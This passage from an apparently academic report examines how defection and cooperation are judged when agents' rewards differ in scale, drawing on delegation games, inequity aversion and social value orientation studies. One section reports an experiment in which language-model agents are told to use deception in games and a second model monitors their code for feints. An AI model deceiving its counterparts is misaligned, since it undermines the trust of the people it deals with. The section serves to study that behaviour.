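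With both methods, irrelevant policies can change whether a move counts as defection. Suppose the researcher adds a poor policy for agent 1 that earns it −4 against one of agent 2's policies, while agent 2's range stays at 10. Agent 1's range doubles to 8, so its loss of 3 becomes 0.375 after normalisation, which is less than agent 2's unchanged gain of 0.4. Agent 2's departure from mutual cooperation then no longer counts as defection, even if agent 1 never uses the new policy. PSRO adds policies in every round, so a verdict based on normalised payoffs could change between rounds even if the payoffs of the policies being compared stayed the same.

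Normalising also treats every agent as having equal stakes. If agent 1's harvest varied only between 3.00 and 3.04 apples, a loss of 0.03 apples would still count as 0.75 of its range. That may be reasonable if nobody knows how one agent's points compare with another's. If the points share a unit, though, normalising discards information about which agents have more to lose.

### Delegation games

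Normalisation works better for comparing two parties' preferences than for adding up their payoffs. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, use it to compare preferences, but measure welfare by averaging the raw payoffs. They study people, called principals, who each leave their decisions to one AI agent. The agents' choices determine both their own payoffs and the principals'. Principals may do badly because an agent does not serve its own principal (a control problem) or because the agents do not work well together (a cooperation problem). Either problem can come from differing preferences or from a lack of ability, so the paper defines four measures.

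To compare an agent with its principal, Sourbut and colleagues first normalise both sets of payoffs:

u_ν = (u − c) / m(u − c),

where c is a central value, such as the average, and m measures the overall size of what remains. The alignment between agent and principal is then

1 − ½ m(û_ν − u_ν),

where û_ν stands for the principal's normalised payoffs. If m meets certain conditions, alignment is 1 exactly when the two rank all gambles over outcomes alike, and 0 exactly when their rankings are opposite. Paying the agent five times as much per point makes no difference.

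Their worked example has two self-driving cars, each of which can take the autobahn or a beach road. If both take the autobahn, each car gets 3, and if both take the beach road, each gets 0. If they split up, the car on the autobahn gets 6 and the other 2. The passengers see things differently:

| Routes of car 1 and car 2 | Payoffs of the cars | Payoffs of the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
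| autobahn, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| beach, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

For simplicity, the example subtracts the midpoint of each party's payoffs and divides by half the range. Car 1's payoff differs most from its passenger's when the car has the beach road to itself, which is worth −1/3 to the car and 1 to the passenger. The gap is 4/3, so their alignment is 1 − (4/3)/2 = 1/3. Car 2's payoffs never differ from its passenger's by more than 1/3, so their alignment is 5/6.

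Using the range has a flaw even here, because it counts the normalised payoffs (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1) as maximally misaligned although they are not exact opposites. The general definition rules this method out. The paper's experiments use the average as c and the square root of the summed squares as m, which amounts to normalising by variance.

The measure of alignment among the agents is less robust to scale. It compares each agent's normalised payoffs with those of the group as a whole, and agents with larger payoffs count for more. With the settings of the paper's experiments, the two agents in the eight-number example have a collective alignment of about 0.28. Multiplying agent 2's rewards by five raises this to about 0.76, even though the agents are as much at odds as before, because the group's payoff then consists mostly of agent 2's own. Sourbut and colleagues guarantee only that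 the measure stays the same when the ranking of outcomes by total payoff is unchanged.

Their result on maximal welfare bears most directly on defection. Suppose every agent has exactly its principal's preferences, and the agents are skilled enough to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff for themselves. This outcome is certain to be Pareto-optimal for the principals, but it is guaranteed to give them their own highest total only if the ratio of the principal's scale to the agent's scale is the same for every principal-agent pair. In the example with the cars, the ratios are 1/3 and 1 (the paper prints them in the wrong order), so even perfectly aligned cars might not choose what is best for the passengers overall.

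The eight-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose its payoffs are the principals' harvests in apples, and each agent trains on its principal's payoffs divided by their range. Each agent then ranks all outcomes as its principal does. The agents' total reward is highest under mutual cooperation, which gives the principals 9 apples, but the principals' total is highest, at 10 apples, when agent 2 exploits agent 1. Somebody who cares only about the number of apples will consider the agents miscalibrated, while somebody who thinks principal 1 should not go hungry for one extra apple may prefer mutual cooperation.

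In simulations of 100,000 games, principals could lose out in this way even when every agent was perfectly aligned and the agents reached their own best total. The loss disappeared when the ratios were equal. Another experiment varied one of the four measures at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games of about ten outcomes at each setting. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than ability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data. Estimating an agent's ability requires comparing what it achieved with what it could have achieved, and agents of fixed ability may never reach those other outcomes.

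### Comparing agents only within a role

Many groups contain several agents in each role, so a researcher can add payoffs within each role and keep the totals separate. Suppose that, in the group of six fast and four slow gatherers, one fast agent starts firing its beam. It gains 2 points, the other fast agents lose 5 between them, and the slow agents lose 1 between them. The fast agents' total falls by 3 and the slow agents' total by 1, so the agent has defected no matter how points convert between roles.

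Now suppose the slow agents gain 4 points because they face less competition from fast rivals. The fast agents' total still falls by 3, so the overall result depends on whether a slow agent's point is worth more than 3/4 of a fast agent's. Comparing rewards within roles settles conflicts only among agents that share a role, so it doesn't help if every agent has a different role.

A traditional way around this is to make the roles interchangeable. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, describe a method resembling the veil of ignorance, in which chance assigns the two roles before play and each player has a plan for both. But the averaged payoffs mix points from different reward functions. In the eight-number game, two players who always cooperate average (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. If both cooperate in role 1 and defect in role 2, they average (0 + 10)/2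 = 5, so exploitation looks better for both. If we first divide each role's points by their range, the averages are 0.675 and 0.5, and cooperation looks better. Random roles therefore still require a choice of weights, now for comparing one player's points in two roles.

### Splitting an asymmetric game into two symmetric ones

Tuyls and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no conversion between players' payoffs. Let A be the matrix of player 1's payoffs and B that of player 2's, with equally many strategies for both. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. The theorem covers strategies x (for player 1) and y (for player 2) whose supports are equal. They form an equilibrium of the original game exactly when

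y is an equilibrium of the symmetric game with matrix A, and x is an equilibrium of the symmetric game with matrix Bᵀ,

where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged. In each symmetric game, one population plays against itself.

For player 1's strategy x to be a best response to player 2's strategy y, every action in x must do as well as possible against y, and this depends only on y and player 1's payoffs A. If y uses the same actions as x, then y is also a best response to itself in game A, so player 2's strategy solves the game made from player 1's payoffs. The same reasoning gives the result for x, and it works in reverse.

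In the concert game, player 1 gets 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. The symmetric game with these payoffs has a mixed equilibrium in which the population chooses Bach with probability 2/5. In the symmetric game with player 2's payoffs, that probability is 3/5. Combining these two equilibria gives the mixed equilibrium of the original game, in which player 1 chooses Bach with probability 3/5 and player 2 with probability 2/5.

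The theorem's practical benefit is easier plotting. When both players have three or more strategies, each player's path depends on the other's current policy, so no single static plot shows the whole process. But each symmetric game can have its own plot. Tuyls and colleagues use the theorem in their 2018 work on empirical games to analyse a measured poker game with two roles.

Because of the condition on supports, the two symmetric games can miss equilibria. In Chicken, one player drives on while the other swerves at each pure equilibrium, so the supports differ, and the symmetric games reveal only the half-and-half mix. Finding the pure equilibria requires renumbering player 2's actions and repeating the analysis. Trying every renumbering finds all equilibria of a non-degenerate game, because the two players' equilibrium strategies in such a game always use equally many actions. With three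 actions there are 6 orders to try, but with six there are 720.

The theorem also does not describe how agents learn in the original game. In the symmetric version of Chicken, learning settles at the half-and-half mix, but two separate learners move away from it. Stability carries over only for strict equilibria, where any player that switches alone does worse. If x and y are strict equilibria of their symmetric games and both always play the same single action, then (x, y) is also stable in the original game.

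Most importantly, the theorem concerns equilibria, not total payoffs. Splitting the eight-number game yields two symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas. When one agent leaves mutual cooperation, the total falls from 6 to 4 in the game made from agent 1's payoffs and from 12 to 10 in the game made from agent 2's. Both moves are defections with equal weights, but in the original game agent 2's departure raises the total from 9 to 10. Each symmetric game contains only one agent's payoffs, so its total only shows whether that agent's payoffs satisfy 2R > T + S.

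### A test without weights

One can also drop totals and use only Pareto comparisons. In the eight-number game, as in the running example, mutual defection fails this test, but either agent exploiting the other does not.

Sourbut and colleagues nevertheless favour Pareto comparisons for AI agents, because we may not know how well off such an agent is, or the question may be meaningless. They point to results in economics showing that, if agents can randomise over outcomes, every Pareto-optimal outcome has the highest weighted total under some set of non-negative weights. In the example, agent 2's exploitation of agent 1 has the highest total if agent 2's points count for at least 3/4 as much as agent 1's. The Pareto test doesn't require choosing weights, because an outcome passes if at least one set of weights would support it.

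### Unequal payoffs in the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

People have disagreed about such cases since the earliest experiments. EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* dates the game's apparent debut to January 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation. This is the experiment that a reader of Turner's post cited, in which AA and JW argued over who should earn how much. They were Armen Alchian of the University of California, Los Angeles, and John Williams of RAND. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, with Alchian's first:

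| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Alchian and Williams played 100 rounds. Alchian began by expecting both to defect, while Williams soon started to cooperate. After about ten rounds both were cooperating, but Alchian still defected occasionally because Williams was earning more, and Williams usually retaliated in the next round. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

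Both players kept notes. *fairness vs goodness*, a blog post about the experiment, quotes Williams as writing "I'll teach him the hard way" and Alchian as complaining "He won't share." If both had cooperated in every round, as Williams wanted, Williams would have earned 100 points and Alchian 50.

Alchian's moves were defections in Turner's sense under any plausible weights. By leaving mutual cooperation, he gained 0.5 points and made Williams lose 2, so his points would have had to count at least four times as much as Williams's for the move not to be a defection. A commenter on the blog post suggested that Alchian defect once after every four rounds of mutual cooperation. If Williams had tolerated this, each would have earned 3 points in five rounds, instead of 2.5 for Alchian and 5 for Williams, but their total would have fallen from 7.5 to 6.

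Alchian cared about who had more, so the two players were not arguing about the exchange rate between their points. Comparing who has more requires a common zero as well as a common unit. Normalising each player's payoffs from his worst outcome (0%) to his best (100%) would have reversed the comparison. Mutual cooperation would then give Alchian 75% and Williams 67%, so Alchian would already be ahead and Williams would have the better claim to a larger share.

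The blog post's writer sided with Williams, but would have had somewhat more sympathy for Alchian if Alchian had lost points through mutual cooperation, as agent 1 loses apples in the example with unequal endowments. The writer also suggests that Williams could have given Alchian points in return for cooperating. Giving him 25 points over the 100 rounds would have left each with 75, whereas the pattern of regular defections would have left each with 60. Learning agents could do the same only if a designer let them transfer reward, as Willis and colleagues do. If the agents' rewards are in different units, the designer would first have to decide how many of agent 2's points agent 1 receives for each of its own points that it gives up.

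## When agents receive the same payoffs but value them differently

A designer can change the reward each agent learns from without moving apples between agents. One gatherer may learn only from its own apples, while another also earns reward when its partner eats. The environment still gives each agent one point per apple it eats, which is its extrinsic reward. The reward an agent learns from is its subjective reward, and researchers call the part the designer adds intrinsic reward.

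The distinction between extrinsic and subjective rewards offers a way to relax Turner's requirement. If the environment assigns extrinsic rewards to all agents by the same rule, a researcher can judge defection by adding up those rewards, even though the agents learn from different subjective ones.

### Learning, copying and judging

A single experiment may use different quantities to train agents, to choose which policies to copy and to evaluate the outcome. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, trained a population of 50 agents on Cleanup and Harvest, five at a time. Each agent learned from its extrinsic reward (apples minus fines) plus an intrinsic reward, which a small neural network calculated from the rewards of all five agents. The training program periodically copied the policies of agents with high individual extrinsic returns.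 In one version, all five agents in a game used the same reward network, and the program copied these networks according to the group's total extrinsic return. The researchers evaluated the outcome by the group's total extrinsic return, how equally the agents shared it and how often they fined one another.

Only copying and judging require different agents' rewards to be on a common scale. Wang and colleagues used extrinsic rewards for both, so they could let the intrinsic rewards vary between agents.

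### Caring about the other agent's harvest

Suppose an agent in the running example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) adds a fraction w of the other agent's harvest to its own. Its subjective payoffs are then

R = 3 + 3w, S = 4w, T = 4, P = 1 + w.

The agent prefers to cooperate against a cooperator if 3 + 3w > 4, and against a defector if 4w > 1 + w. Both conditions hold exactly when w > 1/3, because defecting always gives the agent 1 more apple and the other agent 3 fewer, which changes the subjective payoff by 1 − 3w.

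| w | R | S | T | P | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | defecting |
| 1/4 | 3.75 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | defecting |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | cooperating |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | cooperating |

The last row is the pooled game from the beginning of the report. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses two terms for this from the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. The rules of the game set the payoffs in the "given matrix", but each player acts on an "effective matrix" that also reflects how that player values what the others receive.

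The threshold of 1/3 matches the one that Willis and colleagues found for transfers of reward. If two agents each keep 75% of their harvest and give the other 25%, each values the other's apples a third as much as its own. Willis and colleagues also study two games with three agents. In the first, a cooperator gives 1.5 points to each of the others, and in the second it gives 3 points to a single neighbour. If every agent shares its reward equally with both others, each may keep at most 60% in either game. But in the second game, each agent can keep 75% if it shares only with the agent whose cooperation benefits it.

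These percentages differ, but in both games an agent has to value a point for anyone it affects at a third of a point for itself, because a defector gains 1 point and the others lose 3 in total. If ten agents played the first kind of game and each divided what it gave away equally among the others, each could keep only 25% of its reward. Agents in a group may therefore have to give away most of their reward even though none needs to value any one partner's reward highly.

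### Judging by apples or by subjective rewards

Let agent 1 have w = 1/2 and agent 2 have w = 0. Agent 1 then always cooperates and agent 2 always defects, so agent 1 harvests 0 apples and agent 2 harvests 4. Relative to mutual cooperation, agent 2 gains 1 apple and agent 1 loses 3. With apples weighted equally, this is a defection in Turner's sense, regardless of how either agent values the outcome.

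Cooperation can also be classified by either apples or subjective rewards. Two agents with w = 1/2 that do not fire at each other are cooperating in Turner's sense if payoffs are measured in apples, because each gives up an apple it could gain by defecting. They are not cooperating if payoffs are measured in subjective rewards, because neither would gain by defecting. If one of them fires by accident, the shot is a defection in apples but not in subjective rewards. Counting apples measures the shot's effect on the harvest but is a poor guide to what the agent was trying to achieve.

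Adding up subjective rewards can also change whether a move lowers the total, as happened earlier when only one agent cared about the other's apples. If the agents' concern for each other is w₁ and w₂, agent 2's departure from mutual cooperation changes the sum by

(1 + w₁) × 1 − (1 + w₂) × 3.

Each apple counts once for the agent that eats it, plus however much the other agent cares about it. Sympathy rarely changes whether a move is a defection here. If agent 2 is selfish, its move stops being a defection only when agent 1 values agent 2's apples more than twice as much as its own.

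Spite changes the verdict more easily. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists among human motives a competitive orientation, in which a person tries to maximise the difference between their own outcome and other people's. This corresponds to w₂ = −1. When agent 2 leaves mutual cooperation, it goes from level with its partner to 4 apples ahead, so its subjective reward rises by 4. A selfish agent 1 loses 3, so the total rises by 1 and agent 2 has not defected, but only because agent 1's loss adds to agent 2's subjective reward. The same is true for any w₂ below −2/3. This is a good reason to judge by apples, unless the researcher wants what an agent gains from another's loss to count in its favour.

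Some subjective rewards are hard to value in terms of another agent's apples. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, for example, have trained agents on rewards modelled on moral theories, including one that penalises an agent for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. With such a reward, a researcher can still count the apples both agents harvested.

### Inequity aversion

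The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. In a group of N players with extrinsic payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's subjective payoff is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other players. The number α measures aversion to being behind, which resembles envy, and β measures aversion to being ahead, which resembles guilt.

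In the running example, equal harvests leave R = 3 and P = 1 unchanged. An exploiter is 4 apples ahead, so T becomes 4 − 4β. Its victim is 4 apples behind, so S becomes −4α. If β exceeds 1/4, the agent prefers to return cooperation. But it never prefers to cooperate with a defector, because −4α is always less than 1. Enough guilt therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game like the Stag Hunt, where agents may still defect out of fear but not out of greed, and envy increases that fear by lowering S.

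Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to games with many steps. Two gatherers with equal harvests seldom eat at the same moment, so a comparison at every step would make each of them look ahead in turn. Their agents instead compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A β of 0.05 would be far too small to prevent defection in the running example, but the two settings are not comparable. With a fading factor of 0.975, which Wang and colleagues use in a similar calculation, an agent that earns 1 point per step builds up a running total of nearly 40.

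With inequity aversion, the agent's own learning also requires comparable rewards. If agent 2 received five points per apple and agent 1 received one, then after each had harvested 3 apples, agent 1 would be 12 points behind and incur an envy penalty. The formula depends on who has more, as did the dispute between Alchian and Williams, so it needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

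Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents on the games Cleanup and Harvest. Agents could move, pick apples and fine each other. Each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target. Selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents earned a high total return, and two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help there, probably because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that overpicked. The group lost a great deal of reward to these fines.

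In each game, delaying the intrinsic reward removed its benefit. Hughes and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion helps partly by giving agents an early warning. An agent that overpicks gets ahead of the others straight away, long before the damage appears.

They also give a simple model of why guilt deters defection only when enough of the group cooperates. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d, a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, and a share q of the group cooperates. The defector then earns q(d − c) more than the group's average. If its guilt is b times this lead, defecting is worth less to it than cooperating once bq exceeds 1. With b = 2, more than half the group must cooperate. A lone guilt-prone agent among selfish ones would feel little guilt if it defected, and the others exploit it if it cleans anyway.

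A smaller experiment shows how far subjective rewards can distort a verdict. Each of two agents had its own room, and one began with twice as many apples. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the other's remaining apples, but it received none of them. Selfish agents never pressed it, while envious agents did. If α = 5 and the poorer agent has 5 apples while a selfish neighbour has 10, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the poorer agent a payoff of 5 − 5 × 5 = −20 before the button is pressed and 5 afterwards. It gains 25, the neighbour loses 10, and the sum of subjective payoffs rises by 15. In apples, the same action destroys 10 of the 15. It is not a defection on either measure, because it raises the sum of subjective payoffs and gains the agent no apples. Measured in apples, it is what Turner calls sabotage.

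### Social value orientation

McKee and colleagues use a different formula, based on how people prefer to divide outcomes between themselves and others. They represent a division as an angle,

θ = arctan( average reward of the others / own reward ),

which is 0° if the agent receives everything, 45° if it receives as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others receive everything. Each agent has a target angle, its social value orientation (SVO), and learns from

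Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |target angle − actual angle|.

Here w is the weight of the penalty for missing the target. An agent with a target of 0° is called individualistic, one with 45° prosocial and one with 90° altruistic. Let c be the penalty for missing the target by 45°. In the running example, the three orientations then have these subjective payoffs:

| Target | R | S | T | P | Preference if c > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
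| 0° | 3 − c | −2c | 4 | 1 − c | always defect |
| 45° | 3 | −c | 4 − c | 1 | do whatever the other does |
| 90° | 3 − c | 0 | 4 − 2c | 1 − c | always cooperate |

The prosocial agent again faces something like a Stag Hunt. Its penalty depends only on how the apples are divided, so the penalty is no greater for mutual defection than for equal, large harvests. Despite its name, the individualistic agent dislikes the other agent's share, so it gains 1 + c by defecting, whereas a purely selfish agent gains 1.

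Multiplying every agent's extrinsic reward by the same number leaves the angles unchanged, but rescaling only one agent's reward changes them. If agent 2 received five points per apple, equal harvests would give agent 1 an angle of 79° and agent 2 an angle of 11°. A prosocial agent 1 would then try to take more than half the apples, and a prosocial agent 2 would try to take fewer than half.

### Mixed and uniform populations

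McKee and colleagues tested whether diversity helps by training populations of 30 agents and drawing groups of five from them. For each of two games, Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, they trained twelve uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, in which the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with standard deviations from about 6° to 11°. The table gives the average total return and an equality score, where 1 means all agents earned the same.

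| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Uniform populations of altruists had the highest total return in Harvest but divided it very unequally. Each agent wanted the others to have more than itself, which they could not all achieve, and most agents served the group while a few collected the apples. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return. In Harvest, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

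The evidence that diversity itself was responsible is weaker than these averages suggest. The mixed populations had average targets of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°, while the uniform ones had targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, so the two sets differ in more than diversity. At 45°, the only average they share, the mixed populations did somewhat better in Harvest, but results varied a lot between runs, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The best mixed populations were nearly altruistic, and no uniform population had a 75° target for comparison. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median return in Harvest when the average target was high, but not clearly in Cleanup.

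The experiment does show that agents with different subjective rewards can be compared on one scale. In the populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and cleaned more of the river. McKee and colleagues calculated the total, the median and the equality score from extrinsic returns, and these measures would mean little if an apple gave some agents more extrinsic reward than others.

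### From individual to common reward

*SocialJax* compares groups whose agents all have the same degree of concern for one another. In its reward-exchange experiments, each agent keeps part of every reward and divides the rest among the others. The researchers describe the arrangement by how much an agent gains from another's reward relative to its own, which is the w used above. At w = 0 each agent has its individual reward, and at w = 1 all have a common one. These are the average returns in four of the nine environments:

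| Environment | w = 0 | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 3/4 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coins, two agents collect coins, and each has its own colour. Under the usual rules, an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour earns 1 and the other loses 2, so taking the coin changes the taker's subjective reward by 1 − 2w. If *SocialJax* uses these numbers, the theoretical threshold is w = 1/2, where the returns level off. In Gift Refinement, agents can give away tokens that become more valuable in the recipient's hands, and any reduction in sharing lowered the return.

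A common reward did not produce the best result in Cleanup. The researchers suggest that an agent then cannot easily tell which of its actions earned the reward, and may benefit from others' work without contributing. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the returns at w = 1/2 and w = 3/4 had standard deviations of 340 and 410. Even so, sharing a goal evidently isn't enough if agents cannot learn how to reach it.

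*SocialJax* also tested five SVO targets from 0° to 90°. The altruistic target (90°) gave the highest return in all nine environments. In Cleanup, the return was near zero up to 22.5°, then rose to 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. The paper reports that the lowest returns came at 0°, but in all three versions of Harvest, returns were slightly lower at 22.5° and 45° than at 0°. A little concern for others may therefore not raise returns in an environment where restraint is hard to learn.

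The results also support the suspicion that a target of 0° differs from ordinary selfishness. In Coins, agents with individual rewards earned 39, while SVO agents with a target of 0° earned 12. The penalty for the other agent's share probably contributed to this gap, though the training runs may also have differed in other ways. Using the 0° agents as the selfish baseline would overstate how much concern for others improves rewards.

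*SocialJax* compares uniform groups that differ in how much weight their agents give to others. Within each group, all agents give others the same weight. In Turner's terms, both their extrinsic and their subjective rewards are symmetric.

### Language models with different objectives

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* puts agents with different objectives in the same game. The three types of agent are all copies of Kimi-K2, and only their instructions differ. One is told to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deception or exploitation, and the third to use deception where it helps. None of them learns from a numerical reward during play. In each of ten stages, each agent writes a program to play ten rounds of a game, and after the first stage it can read the opponent's previous program before writing. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

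They measured how many of the game's points each type earned against each other type. All three earned most when they played the cooperative type. Under the replicator equation, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, which has the same basic conflict as Coins. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so which type prevailed depended on the starting mix.

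The replicator equation required this common scale, but the agents did not have to share an objective, because an objective affects the result only through the programs an agent writes. Points alone could not show whether an agent had deceived anyone, since a deceptive agent that earned the same points as an honest one would be indistinguishable from it in the payoff matrix. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-4o, read the programs and look for features such as feints, which it found in significant numbers only among the deceptive agents.

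### The evolution of preferences

Economists have long separated what people want from what makes their behaviour spread, an approach Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed in the early 1990s. People may act on different preferences, but a preference spreads only if those who hold it do well by a measure that is the same for everyone, such as number of offspring or material wealth. If the apple game were modelled this way, each agent's subjective rewards would determine what it does, and its harvest would determine how many copies it leaves.

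Suppose a population of altruists with w = 1/2 and selfish agents is paired at random, and no agent can see what its partner wants. The altruists always cooperate and the selfish agents always defect, so the altruists die out, just as cooperators do under the replicator equation. Even if the outcome satisfies the altruists' own values, that doesn't help them reproduce.

The result can change if agents recognise each other's preferences. If guilt-prone agents with β above 1/4 replace the altruists, two of them can cooperate and harvest 3 each, but one that meets a selfish agent defects and harvests 1. When guilt-prone agents make up a share x of the population, they harvest 1 + 2x on average, while selfish agents always harvest 1, so the guilt-prone share grows. Altruists would gain nothing from recognition, because they cooperate even with partners they know to be selfish.

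Preferences can also spread without recognition if similar agents tend to meet. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability σ and a random agent otherwise. Cooperating types then harvest 3σ − 1 more than defecting ones, so they spread if σ exceeds 1/3. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that, under certain conditions, selection in such a population favours agents that maximise

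(1 − κ) u(a, b) + κ u(a, a),

with κ equal to σ. Here u(a, b) is the material payoff from playing a against b. The second term is what the agent would earn if its partner did the same as it does, so κ measures how far the agent asks what would happen if everybody acted that way. In the running example, such an agent prefers to cooperate when κ exceeds 1/3.

Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern in neural networks. Without intrinsic rewards, their agents had a total return of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When agents were grouped at random, giving each one its own evolving reward network didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because the networks mostly evolved to benefit their own agents. Returns were very high when the program grouped cooperative agents together, but this grouping had no effect on agents without reward networks.

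The version in which all five agents shared a reward network did equally well with random groups and roughly matched the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. So the most successful method that did not depend on sorting agents gave every agent in a game the same rule for calculating subjective reward. This method also assumed that agents know one another's rewards exactly, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true outside a simulation.

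Populations can also learn to cooperate when no agent values the others' payoffs. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that variation in learning speed can keep a population of purely selfish, short-sighted learners out of universal defection. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect. Cooperative behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a prosocial reward function.

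### Who chooses the extrinsic payoff?

One objection to judging by extrinsic rewards is that the researcher chooses these too, including that an apple is worth 1 point and that a fine takes 50 from its target. Suppose an envious agent starts to police Harvest. Over an episode, it picks 20 more apples and the other four agents pick 60 more between them, but it imposes three fines. Everyone may be better off in apples. In points, the policing agent gains 17 (20 minus 3 for using the beam), the others lose 90 (60 minus 150), and the total falls by 73. Whether policing is a defection or a benefit to the group therefore depends on whether fines count as well as apples.

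Hughes and colleagues plot both measures for Harvest and use the gap between them to detect the waste. A fine that destroys food is a real loss to the group, but counting a fine as a loss makes less sense if it is only a signal that the designer added to discourage overpicking.

The researcher must also choose how to combine the extrinsic payoffs into a measure of welfare. Willis and colleagues point out that this choice affects which games count as social dilemmas. If welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player, following a principle of John Rawls, the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer meets their definition, because an agent that cooperates with a defector lowers the smallest payoff from 1 to 0. Chicken still does, because a driver who swerves when the other goes straight avoids a crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

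Researchers who measure behaviour instead of payoffs still have to make the choice. *SocialJax* measures cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. Altruistic agents sometimes leave apples for others, but nobody picks them, which raises the cooperation score and lowers everyone's return.

A researcher can partly answer the objection by fixing the extrinsic payoff before training and applying it to every agent, so that an agent's spite or sympathy cannot change the verdict afterwards. This prevents special treatment of a particular agent, but it does not show that apples were the right thing to count. It also works only if the environment gives all agents the same kind of payoff.
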